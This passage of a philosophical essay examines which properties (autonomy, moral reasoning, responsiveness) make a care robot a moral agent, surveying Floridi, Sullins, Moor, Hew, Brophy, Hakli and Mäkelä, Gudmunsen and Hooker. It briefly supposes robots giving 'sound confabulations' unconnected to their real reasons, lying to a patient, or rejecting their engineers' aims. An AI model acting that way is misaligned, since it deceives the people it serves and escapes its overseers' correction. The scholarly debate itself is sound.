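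Daniel Dennett's 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood" gives a different reason to doubt that a sufficient list exists. It is about persons, but a person in the moral sense is an accountable being with both rights and responsibilities, which is close to a moral agent. Dennett discusses six conditions: a person must be rational, be something we can attribute beliefs and desires to, be the object of a certain attitude from others, be able to return that attitude, use language, and be self-conscious in a particular way. He argues that all six are necessary, so his account is not a family resemblance one. He doubts that they are sufficient because he thinks personhood is an ideal that humans only approximate, so any threshold for counting as a person would be arbitrary.

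Dennett's argument counts against a sharp boundary more than against a list. Excluding toddlers from voting isn't arbitrary, even though the exact voting age is. A list could likewise require enough rationality and self-consciousness without saying exactly how much is enough. People most want help with borderline cases, though, and such a list would be least helpful there.

### Which claim survives

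The weakest of the three claims is that philosophers have not agreed on a list, and it is plainly true, despite Himma's report of a consensus. But they could disagree in much the same way even if one of the existing lists were exactly right, because its defenders could not point to an undisputed moral agent that has the listed properties and no others that might matter.

The claim that no single list serves every purpose also holds up, and it has better support than the fact that people disagree. Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility would be enough to establish it. But the claim would still be true if Smith is right that there is only one kind, because the properties that make a robot competent enough for the hospital need not make it answerable to a complaints board.

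The strongest claim, that there is no correct list for any purpose, has been neither proven nor refuted. It would follow from the stronger form of the comparison with games, or from the view that moral agency depends entirely on how others relate to an entity, but the arguments for applying either to moral agency are not strong enough. The best way to refute the claim would be to produce a list for some particular purpose and show that nothing is missing from it. For blame, at least, nobody has yet done this in a way the other side accepts.

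## On what grounds can some properties be chosen for robots?

A hospital that has to decide this year whether a care robot may withhold a dose can't wait for philosophers to agree on a list of properties, so it has to look for some and ignore the rest. Philosophers who write about robots also select properties, but for different reasons, and what a selection can show depends on the reason for it. Some choose properties that anyone can observe, others choose properties that engineers might realistically build, and one looks for a single property whose absence would rule robots out as moral agents.

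### Agreeing on what to observe

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders start from the fact that any description of a thing includes some of its features and leaves out others. They call the set of features under observation a level of abstraction. A nurse might describe the care robot by when it makes its rounds, what patients tell it and whether it hands over the drug, while an engineer might describe it by its program. Floridi and Sanders think that whether something is an agent, or a moral agent, depends on the level of abstraction.

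At a given level, an agent must have three properties:

- Interactivity means that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy means that it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose the care robot's next state is s′ = f(s, i), where s is its present state, i is the input and f is the rule. The robot is interactive if different inputs can lead to different next states, as when a refusal sends it away from the bed. It is autonomous if its state can change without input, as when an internal clock starts its rounds. This is a very weak kind of autonomy, since a wall clock has it too. The robot is adaptable if f itself can change, as when it calls a nurse sooner after a bad night.

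The choice of level matters most for adaptability. The nurse sees a robot that has changed its rules, while the engineer sees one that has followed a fixed procedure for learning from bad nights. The robot is therefore an agent at the nurse's level but not at the engineer's, and it seems we could get whichever verdict we wanted by choosing the level to suit. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) discusses the problem of relativism. We could reply that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but this only helps once we know what purpose the term "moral agent" serves. The method doesn't favour machines, either. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents.

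Floridi and Sanders then evaluate agents by a threshold on the observed features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. This works best for software, where the features can be numbers. Suppose the ward's staff score the harm of each action from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 3. The robot is good if every action scores 3 or less. If withholding the dose scores 6, the robot is evil, even if it handled the previous ten thousand doses perfectly. Few nurses would meet this standard over a whole career. The people who choose the scale and the threshold also do all the moral thinking, so the robot doesn't need to know that pain is bad.

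Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence, which they call "mind-less morality". They separate morality from responsibility, so their moral agents don't need free will, mental states or responsibility, and can include animals and organisations. Calling the robot evil in this sense might give the hospital a reason to repair or remove it, but not to blame it. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, overlook the separation between morality and responsibility when they report that Floridi and Sanders equate moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects.

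### Behaviour that looks intended

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this approach but requires more. The robot must be autonomous in the engineer's sense, which means that nobody else is directly controlling it. Since bacteria and computer viruses also meet this condition, he adds two more. The robot's behaviour must be so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, and it must make sense only if we assume that the robot has a responsibility to some other moral agent. He claims that meeting all three conditions at a reasonable level of abstraction is sufficient for a robot to be a moral agent. He doesn't require the robot's intentions and beliefs to be real.

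Sullins's example is a robot that cares for elderly people and behaves as if it believed it had a duty to them. He thinks robots that fall short of this, but act autonomously and seem to have intentions, would still deserve some moral consideration. We would need a good reason to destroy one, but its owners and operators would bear most of the blame for what it did, as with a guard dog.

Whether a robot meets Sullins's second condition depends on who is explaining its behavior. A nurse may be able to understand the robot only by supposing that it wants to spare the patient pain, while an engineer with the program and enough time might never have to suppose this. Sullins asks for a reasonable level of abstraction, so his condition depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

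He also wavers on how much understanding the robot needs. He says that apparent beliefs are enough, but then requires the robot carer to understand its role in the health care system's responsibility to the patient. If this understanding must be real, his list is much closer to Semler's, which requires moral understanding. He says that no such carer was available in 2006, yet concludes that the modest robots of the time were already moral agents "of a sort" at some levels. Anyone who uses his list to argue that a robot is a moral agent should say which standard they are using.

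### Grades instead of a pass mark

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sorts machines into four kinds. Ethical impact agents are those whose actions have good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner be on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that has to give out the right amount of money. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about various situations and find reasonable solutions when principles conflict. Full ethical agents, such as normal adults, also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

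A drug drawer that stays locked for four hours after each dose would be an implicit ethical agent, while a robot that weighed a patient's refusal against the pain it expected the patient to feel later might be an explicit one.

Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, because implicit ones are too modest a goal and full ones might never exist. This is a good reason for choosing a research target, and it holds even if consciousness matters to responsibility. But he also argues that a machine could make ethical decisions without consciousness or free will, as a chess program makes good moves without either. This analogy works better for decisions than for blame. A good chess move is good whoever makes it, and the same may be true of a decision about a dose, but a complaints board also needs to know whether it can blame whoever made the decision. Moor answers that we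 could hold such a robot causally responsible and repair it.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate technologies on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program that helps people learn medical ethics, is the other way round. Neither machine is more advanced than the other overall, which a single ranking would hide. A hospital could use the scales to limit a robot's autonomy until its ethical sensitivity matched it. But the scales don't specify how much of each property is enough for moral agency.

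The right grade also depends on the robot's job. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen wants care robots to make explicit ethical decisions, because good care has to be adapted to each patient, but only within limits that people have set in advance. He doesn't want surgical robots to do this, because a robot that changed course for ethical reasons during an operation might injure the patient. In the same paper, Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson are glad that their machines lack the qualities that make humans responsible. They don't want machines to be able to act unethically, and they want the blame to go to the people who design and build the machines.

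### Ruling robots out, or putting them to work

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew looks for one necessary condition for moral agency that robots fail, rather than for sufficient conditions. He proposes that an agent can't deserve praise or blame if other humans supplied all its rules and all the mechanisms that supply them.

To apply this test to a robot S, we find whatever supplied S with its rules, then whatever supplied those suppliers with theirs, and so on. If every chain leads back to a human in a finite number of steps, S is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for it. A mousetrap fails at the first step, and a robot that learns fails at the second, because a human programmer wrote the program that changes its rules. Hew thinks self-modifying code and evolutionary computing fail in the same way. He finds neural networks more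 promising, but not if humans train them.

Hew considers whether human responsibility might dwindle if machines built other machines over many generations. He answers that a mousetrap at the end of the series is no more praiseworthy than any other mousetrap, and that the humans are still responsible for it.

The test must not rule out adult humans, so Hew proposes that an adult in her right mind supplies some of her own rules. One chain of suppliers then leads back to her forever. But a robot that rewrites some of its rules also seems to supply some of its own. Hew would reply that the part of the robot that does the rewriting never changes. Much of the way humans learn may not change either, but it comes from evolution rather than from another person. Hew therefore gives special weight to the fact that people made the robot's rules, and he needs more than the mousetrap example to justify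 this. Even if his test is right, a robot that passed it would be only a candidate for moral agency.

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) proposes ten criteria for large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Brophy argues that older criteria assumed people could inspect a machine's rules and trace its decisions. A language model's processing is spread over billions of parameters, and its explanation of an answer may not match the process that produced it. Brophy therefore judges these systems mainly by what they do.

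Five of Brophy's ten criteria concern moral judgement. A system's outputs should fall within the range of defensible human responses (moral concordance), fit the circumstances (context sensitivity) and reflect consistent values (normative integrity). The system should also acknowledge reasonable disagreement (metaethical awareness) and handle new dilemmas creatively (moral imagination). The other five criteria are resilience under attack, corrigibility (people can reliably correct the system), partial transparency, functional autonomy (it can work without constant oversight) and trustworthiness, which Brophy bases largely on the other criteria.

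Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and asks whether we can safely use them in place of a human decision-maker. He answers the objection that the models only fake morality by saying that he would accept an actor who plays a virtuous person, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do.

If we can't see how a system works, we have good reason to judge it by its outputs when deciding whether to use it. That isn't a reason to think that moral agency consists in producing the right outputs, and Brophy doesn't say it is. But his approach has a drawback even for deciding whether to use a system. He accepts "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that may not reflect how the system reached its decision. If the care robot gave a sound confabulation for withholding the dose, the complaints board would learn that the decision was defensible, but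 not why the robot made it. The robot might have been responding to something irrelevant that will cause it to make a serious mistake with the next patient.

### Three robots, three verdicts

Suppose a hospital has three care robots, and each withholds a dose from a patient who refuses it. The plain robot starts its rounds by a clock and has one fixed rule, never to give a dose after a refusal. The punctual robot has the same rule but learns when each patient is likely to be awake. The deliberating robot weighs the refusal against the expected pain, the risks of the drug and any signs of confusion. It also returns to check on the patient and adjusts how it weighs these factors after a bad night. Nobody is controlling the robots, and there is no evidence that any of them is conscious.

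| Is it a moral agent? | Plain robot | Punctual robot | Deliberating robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | no | yes | yes |
| Sullins | no | no | yes, if only intentions and duties can explain its behaviour |
| Himma | no | no | no, unless it is conscious |

Floridi and Sanders would exclude the plain robot because it can't adapt. The punctual robot qualifies at the nurse's level, and its actions can be good or evil because a late dose can hurt someone. But it learns patients' sleeping habits, which have nothing to do with refusals, so it is odd that this learning should make it a moral agent. Sullins would exclude the punctual robot because one simple rule explains how it treats refusals. Himma thinks the capacities he requires presuppose consciousness, so even the deliberating robot fails his test if it isn't conscious.

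Himma may disagree with Floridi and Sanders mainly about the term "moral agent", because they can call the punctual robot one without saying whether to blame it. His disagreement with Sullins goes beyond the term, because Sullins gives his moral agents responsibilities. He and Sullins would disagree about whether the patient could complain about the deliberating robot's own conduct, and the hospital couldn't settle this by learning more about what the robot did.

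### The case for autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness

None of these authors selects exactly autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness, so that set needs its own defence. It comes from their overlapping lists. Gudmunsen requires autonomy and responsiveness to moral reasons, Semler combines responsiveness with moral concepts and understanding, and Wallach and Allen measure autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Sullins comes close when he says that a robot needs an "autonomous ability to reason and act on those reasons", but his three official conditions are different.

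Autonomy is a reason to attribute the act to the robot. If a remote operator makes the robot withhold the dose, the decision is the operator's. If nobody is controlling the robot, at least nobody else made the decision that night, although other people built it and put it on the ward.

Moral reasoning connects a robot's act to morality. A robot might withhold a drug from a patient because the drawer has jammed, or because its program saves stock at the end of the month. Either way the patient doesn't get the dose, but the robot hasn't considered whether the patient is entitled to refuse it.

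Responsiveness lets people correct the act. Suppose a nurse tells the robot that the patient is delirious with fever and doesn't know what she is refusing. If the robot can recognise this as a reason to reconsider, the nurse can correct it as she would correct a colleague. Otherwise, she can only override it or call an engineer.

A system can have two of these properties without the third. An advice program might reason well about refusals and respond to objections but never decide when to act. The punctual robot acts without supervision and learns from patients' habits, but does no moral reasoning. Another robot might correctly derive its decision from a principle about consent but then ignore new information that the patient is delirious.

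This is a reason to include all three properties, but not to leave out others. The list stops at three because outsiders can test some version of each. The hospital can check whether anyone was controlling the robot. Moor suggests comparing a robot's decisions with those of humans or asking the robot to justify its decisions. He prefers the second because humans often disagree about ethics. To test responsiveness, the hospital can change one fact at a time and check that the decision depends on whether the patient is lucid but not on her accent.

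These tests measure weak versions of the properties. They can show that the robot works without real-time control and gives good reasons for its actions, but not that its aims are its own, that it acted on those reasons, or that it understands why they matter. A property can also be important even if we can't test it. For example, whether someone will drive drunk matters more than whether they can parallel park, but a driving examiner can only test the parking.

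List and Pettit's three conditions for holding a group responsible are a similar selection. The group must have control, which resembles autonomy, and must be able to judge its options, which resembles moral reasoning. It must also face a morally significant choice, which is a condition on the situation rather than the agent. The care robot faces such a choice whenever a patient refuses a dose. List and Pettit don't make responsiveness a separate condition, but a group that couldn't change its choice when its moral judgement changed would hardly have the control they require.

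This comparison shows that people didn't devise a short list without consciousness just so that robots would qualify. But List and Pettit apply their conditions only to groups that are already agents, with something like beliefs and desires. So someone who defends the three properties and leaves out intention can't use their argument without first showing that the robot is an agent. Unlike a robot, these groups also have human members, who can feel blame and change what the group does.

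### Does selecting change the subject?

One might object that a philosopher who drops the hard conditions and finds that robots meet the rest has only given the name "moral agency" to something easier. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. Bertolini and Episcopo complain that theories like Floridi and Sanders's give agency and responsibility a more limited meaning without giving a reason to accept it. They add that holding a machine responsible is useless if it doesn't fear the sanction, because it has no reason to change its behaviour.

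Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, responds to appeals to intuition by pointing out that we let good reasoning override intuition in other fields. For example, we accept that whales are not fish. But biologists did more than redefine "fish", because grouping whales with other mammals explains why they breathe air and suckle their young. Floridi and Sanders can say that their broader concept of a moral agent lets us evaluate software and organisations without first solving the problem of free will. This is an advantage, but we could have it without using the term "moral agent". Brey (2014) instead calls artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", and thinks this is a sound alternative.

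The main danger of using "moral agent" in the broader sense is that people will still draw the conclusions that went with the narrower one. If the hospital reports that its robot is a moral agent, meaning only that it interacts, acts unprompted and adapts, the patient's family may conclude that the robot is to blame, not the managers. Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, recommends discussing how the meanings of words like "agency" and "morality" change when we apply them to machines. That would help, but patients' families are unlikely to read such discussions.

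Changing the meaning of a term can be harmless when everyone knows about the change. Bertolini and Episcopo point out that the law treats companies as persons because this is useful, for example in keeping a company's assets separate from its shareholders', and nobody has to think that a company has an inner life. They think the law could give some robots limited legal personality on similar grounds. But defenders of this status would then have to show that it had good consequences, and evidence that the robot reasoned well about refusals might be irrelevant.

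Anyone who selects properties should therefore say what the selection is for. If a hospital wants to know whether a robot can make certain moral decisions without supervision and respond when people object to them, autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness are suitable properties to test. The hospital's question is close to Behdadi and Munthe's question about which human practices machines should join. The hospital would still have to say how well the robot must do on each test, and with which patients.

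Anyone who chooses properties for robots should also say which ones they left out and why. This selection omits consciousness, feeling and intention, all of which some philosophers consider necessary for moral agency. A property might be left out because we can't test for it, because robots don't need it for a particular job, or because moral agents don't need it. Only the last reason is a claim about moral agency. Moor's case for aiming at explicit ethical agents relies mostly on the second, so anyone who uses it to show that a robot without consciousness is a moral agent needs a further argument.

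Finally, they should say whether they claim that the properties are jointly sufficient, and for what. Sullins claims sufficiency for moral agency, while Hew claims only a necessary condition. The argument so far supports at most the claim that a robot that does well enough on all three chosen properties may be fit to decide about refused doses on a particular ward. If the patient still has a terrible night, the hospital can't use the robot's test results to prove that the robot is to blame.

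## Why choose autonomy, and which kind?

The main argument for including autonomy among the properties for robots is that, without it, the care robot's actions are really those of an operator or a programmer. For example, if a programmer wrote a rule against giving any dose after a refusal, and the robot had nothing left to decide, the programmer seems to have made the decision in advance.

It is much easier to rule out the operator than the programmer. The hospital only has to check that nobody was controlling the robot that night. But the programmer may have decided months earlier what the robot would do. To rule out the programmer, the hospital would have to show that the robot's aims and standards are its own, and people often use "autonomy" to mean something much weaker than that.

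### Four meanings of autonomy

Operational autonomy is the ability to work without real-time human control. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a self-driving car, which can navigate different routes by itself, with a remote-controlled car, which needs a person to steer it constantly. The care robot has operational autonomy if it makes its rounds unsupervised, which the hospital can easily show. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that tornadoes also operate without human help, so this kind of autonomy is not evidence that something is an agent. She is right that it isn't evidence of moral agency, but it does show that no operator is steering the robot.

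How much a system can do without help also doesn't show whose aims it pursues. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this figure isn't a measure of how long a system can act autonomously. It doesn't measure self-governance either, because other people set the tasks.

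Autonomy can also mean the capacity to change one's own rules, which Floridi and Sanders call adaptability. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out that when engineers call a robot autonomous, they often mean that it learns from experience as well as working without an operator. The hospital can show that the care robot has this capacity by comparing its behaviour before and after a patient's bad night. But the robot's new rules may still serve the aim its engineers gave it. If they trained it to keep pain low while using as little of the nurses' time as possible, it may learn many new ways of doing this without assessing whether saving the nurses' time is worth any pain. Véliz gives a real example: algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday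 loans, without assessing whether it is wrong to prey on vulnerable people.

For Kant, autonomy is self-legislation. Autonomous agents can recognise what morality demands and hold themselves to it without an outside authority. One Kantian test is whether your reason for doing something would still make sense if everyone with the same reason did the same. Suppose the robot tells a patient that her painkiller is a vitamin, because lying is the quickest way to get her to swallow it. If every carer lied for this reason, patients would stop believing what carers told them about pills, and the lie would no longer work. A robot with Kantian autonomy would apply the test itself and refrain from lying because the lie fails it. The hospital can check whether the robot lies to patients, but it is much harder to show that an honest robot is holding itself to a moral law rather than behaving as its engineers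 trained it to.

Self-governance means acting on one's own aims and standards. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences, and to identify with them or change them. Formosa and colleagues add that the agent's values must not come from manipulation or oppression, and that the agent must have a real choice between worthwhile options. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. A robot that can only give or withhold a pill has little more choice. A self-governing care robot could decide, for example, that it had been wrong to put the nurses' time before a patient's pain, and stop doing so.

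Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems are much closer to operational autonomy than to self-governance. They compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. But such people are usually still moral agents. If AI systems are not, the reason must be that they can't revise their values, not just that someone else imposed them.

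Véliz argues that people can lack most of the eight kinds of autonomy Nomy Arpaly distinguished and still be responsible for what they do. Enslaved people can be responsible for their actions although others violate their right to run their own lives. Someone who imitates others because she distrusts her own convictions is still a moral agent, and so is a usually calm man who screams at his partner one day and doesn't recognise himself in what he did. Of the kinds of autonomy she considers, Véliz thinks only self-governance and responsiveness to reasons matter, because responsibility depends on them whether or not we call them autonomy.

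So the hospital can show that the robot has operational autonomy and changes its own rules, but it can't argue that the act wasn't the programmer's unless it also shows that the robot is self-governing.

### Engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot would lack this kind of autonomy even if it had every capacity that a moral agent needs. Critics of robot responsibility usually pick one capacity that robots lack, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. To avoid this exchange, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers have already built a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects on its values and adopts those it thinks have the best reasons behind them. They object to how the robot came to have these capacities.

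Their argument relies on Alfred Mele, a philosopher who thinks autonomy depends partly on a person's history. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves working long hours, and when she reflects on her new values, she endorses them. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their present psychology is the same in all relevant respects.

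Mele explains the difference in terms of compulsion. Roughly, a value is compelled if you can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, even by taking steps over time, and you didn't arrange this yourself. For example, a permanent hatred of cigarettes wouldn't be compelled if you had arranged for a hypnotist to give it to you.

A robot differs from Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values it can never shed. Mele thinks these values are still compelled, even though the devil didn't override any earlier ones.

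Hakli and Mäkelä argue that engineers are in the devil's position. A robot won't do or learn anything without an initial objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and receives scores for them, the objective is a reward function that sets the scores. The care robot's reward function might add points when a patient reports less pain and subtract points for using a nurse's time. The robot may learn to behave in ways that surprise its designers, but it will still pursue a high score. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as a value that the robot didn't choose and can't get rid of. They conclude that this undermines the robot's responsibility for anything it does because of that value.

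They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. Like the robot, he didn't choose his first values, but he was able to give them up.

Hakli and Mäkelä say both that having all the capacities "may not be enough" and, more strongly, that robots with all of them "would still not be moral agents". They keep to the stronger claim in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. That claim is difficult to establish because they never show that a robot couldn't shed its engineered values. They already suppose that the robot reflects on its values and adopts the ones with the best reasons behind them. Beth's case shows that such reflection isn't enough, since the brainwashers also fixed what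 her reflection would conclude. Engineers might build a robot like Beth, but one that could come to reject the aim of saving the nurses' time would be more like the mercenary.

Their argument may also apply to humans. Hakli and Mäkelä say that values can be compelled even if no agent compelled them. But then a baby's aversion to pain and desire for food seem to be compelled, because the baby didn't arrange to have them and can't shed them. These desires also guide much of what the baby learns, as a reward function guides a robot. If we aren't responsible for what we do because of such desires, we are responsible for much less than we normally think. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that adults also have many values they can shed, but a robot might acquire such values too.

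### Upbringing and design

The usual reply to arguments like this is that humans don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to certain kinds of outside causes. Their view is compatible with determinism, the claim that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including our choices.

Gudmunsen thinks this answer misses the point. Even if responsible people's choices have outside causes, we can still ask what difference between a robot's history and a human's makes only the human responsible. The problem is clearest in another of Mele's examples. Diana knows everything about the present state and laws of a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, designing it to develop into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man who will do a particular thing thirty years later. In the modified version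 Gudmunsen uses, Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do. Ernie could have the same psychology as a man conceived in the usual way.

The table shows what some philosophers think about Beth and Ernie. All of them accept that ordinary adults are responsible.

| Is this person responsible? | Beth, after the brainwashing | Ernie, in the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson | yes | yes |
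| John Martin Fischer | no | yes |
| Gudmunsen's thesis | no | no |

Frankfurt and Watson think responsibility depends only on what a person is like now. Fischer thinks history matters, but that Diana didn't override anything, so Ernie's way of making decisions is his own. Mele himself says that anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism should accept that Ernie is responsible. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, because a robot is more like Ernie than like Beth. They could point out that the devil's creature can't shed its values, while Ernie perhaps can. But then responsibility depends on whether the agent can shed its values, not on whether someone designed it.

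Gudmunsen instead argues that you aren't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of what you do. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who introduced the term, use it for the cause most strongly and reliably connected with an action. If you travel home, your decision is normally the causal source, because you would usually have gone if you had decided to and stayed if you had decided not to. A flat tyre might also affect whether you get home, but much less reliably.

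This condition allows for ordinary upbringing. Parents influence some of their children's habits and tastes, but they are not the causal source of most of what their children do. A cult that indoctrinates someone from birth might be the source of most of what that person does. According to Gudmunsen, designers usually are the source of most of what their creations do, because they adjust the design to get the result they want. For example, someone designing a golf ball for the moon would choose a heavier material to make up for the weaker gravity.

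Gudmunsen concludes that designing an agent usually undermines its autonomy, but doesn't have to. Engineers could let artificial agents evolve, so that evolutionary forces, rather than the engineers' actions, were the causal source of what the agents did. Choosing an agent's desires at random might also work in principle, but Gudmunsen doubts that this would produce a coherent agent. The care robot has neither kind of history, so it wouldn't be autonomous.

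One problem is that the condition applies only to the actions of other agents. If Beth had acquired Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field, Gudmunsen would accept that she satisfied the condition. But she would have lost her old values just as suddenly, and it is hard to see why the dean's absence would make the new ones any more her own.

Engineers also may not be the causal source of everything their robots do. Diana can foresee Ernie's whole life, whereas engineers often can't predict what a robot will do after it has learned from experience. Suppose the care robot withholds a dose because the patient is lucid, but would have given it if she had been delirious. The robot's assessment of the patient might then be more strongly connected to what it did than any decision the engineers made. Gudmunsen says we can trace the details of a designed agent's actions back to its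 design. But we can trace human actions back to earlier causes too, and the condition is about which cause is most strongly connected to the action.

Gudmunsen argues in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. The thesis is stricter because it adds a condition that leading defenders of those theories, such as Frankfurt and Fischer, don't accept. So the fact that someone designed the care robot is a reason to doubt that it governs itself, but not a conclusive one.

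### Reasons instead of history

According to *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018), an agent can be autonomous even if other people chose its reasons, as long as it has reasons and can give them. On this account, autonomous behaviour can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite or a hiccup can be explained only by physical causes, but if you hold your breath to stop the hiccups, you can also give a reason. The reason doesn't have to be good, but it must be coherent enough to explain what you did.

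Hooker's main example is a household robot that hasn't washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that washing dishes would make this worse. A mechanic found the rust during a check-up and told the robot to stay away from water until it had a protective coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, it is rational to treat it as an agent, even if the owner understands the program well enough to predict everything it does. He thinks it doesn't matter that engineers gave the robot its reasons, because nature and society give us ours.

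This kind of autonomy requires more than working unsupervised, and the hospital can test part of it. A nurse can ask the care robot why it withheld the dose, and unlike a locked drug drawer, it might answer that the patient was lucid, had little pain and had the right to refuse. But a sensible answer might have nothing to do with why the robot withheld the dose. Hooker requires that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the robot, so the hospital can't rely on the conversation alone.

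Hooker also thinks that unethical reasons fail the Kantian test and are therefore incoherent, so unethical behaviour isn't really action. This is why he says truly autonomous machines are ethical. But we normally think that murderers act, and that we can blame them for what they do. On Hooker's view, if the care robot lied about the painkiller, it would not have acted, so its lie could not be a wrongful act.

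He thinks we should ask which incentives lead to good behaviour rather than who is responsible, since physical and social causes determine what all agents do. For example, he suggests that it may help to make designers legally liable for what their machines do, even if the designers took every precaution. We therefore can't use his argument to shift blame from the programmer to the robot, which was the reason for requiring autonomy.

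To decide which tasks the robot can do unsupervised, the hospital can test whether it has operational autonomy, changes its rules sensibly and can give reasons. To blame the robot rather than the programmer, the hospital needs evidence that the robot can reject the aims its engineers gave it when there is good reason to. But a robot that can reject its aims might also stop caring for patients, so the hospital has a good reason not to buy one.

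## Why choose moral reasoning, and what counts as having it?

A care robot that works without supervision will often be alone with a patient when she refuses a dose. Suppose it treats her refusal only as a delay to its round. It might come back in ten minutes or crush the pill into her yoghurt, whichever is quicker. This robot is only a hazard, like a hospital bed with no brakes, and more autonomy would make it more dangerous. To be more than a hazard, it would have to reason morally, which means telling moral considerations from other kinds and working out from them what it ought to do.

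Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) define artificial moral agents as robots "capable of engaging in autonomous moral reasoning", as Formosa and Ryan report in *Making Moral Machines*. The autonomy is only operational, but the reasoning must aim at more than safety and security. *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, also requires autonomy in moral reasoning.

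Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't think anyone has given good reasons to build such robots. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example, which Poulsen and colleagues discuss, is Corti, a system that advises a person on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. The person makes the final decision, so Corti doesn't need moral reasoning. A hospital could have its robot call a nurse after every refusal. This weakens the argument from hazard, because we can often make a machine safer by giving it less to decide.

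The argument still applies to decisions that the robot makes alone. Fossa points out that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, giving that task to an autonomous machine also gives the machine a moral role. Safety features can't replace moral reasoning in these cases. In Formosa and Ryan's example, a circuit-breaker makes a kettle safe by turning it off. A robot has no such option when a patient refuses a dose, since both giving it and withholding it can harm her.

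Even good moral reasoning doesn't remove the hazard, because a swindler can know what is right and do the opposite. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks artificial agents will need moral reasoning but, unlike humans, should not be free to set it aside for selfish reasons.

### Knowing the rules and understanding them

Himma says that knowledge of right and wrong requires four abilities:

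- The agent must have moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible". The care robot must be able to distinguish a dose it may withhold from one it must withhold.
- It must grasp basic moral principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it.
- It must see which facts make a rule relevant. The robot must see that a patient's delirium affects whether her refusal counts, and that her accent doesn't.
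- It must apply the rules correctly in clear cases. Himma's example is knowing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. A clear case for the robot might be forcing a pill into the mouth of a lucid patient who has said no.

Having a concept may take more than using the word correctly. Semler mentions the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, a robot that can think that patients may refuse drugs and that nurses must record doses should also be able to consider whether nurses may refuse drugs. If it can't, it probably has a stored sentence about patients rather than a concept of what is permissible.

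Himma's standard is modest because it covers only clear cases. The robot could meet it and still be unable to decide what to do for a patient who is half asleep, in some pain, and waiting for her daughter.

Semler uses a more demanding standard from the philosopher Alison Hills. You can know that something is wrong because a trustworthy person told you, without understanding why it is wrong. Hills (2009) lists six abilities that understanding requires. Suppose it would be wrong to give the patient the dose because she is lucid and has refused it. To understand why, the robot must be able to:

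1. follow a nurse's explanation of why it would be wrong;
2. explain this in its own words, for example to the patient's daughter;
3. conclude that giving the dose would be wrong from the fact that a lucid patient has refused it;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example that it would be wrong to take blood from a lucid patient who has refused a blood test;
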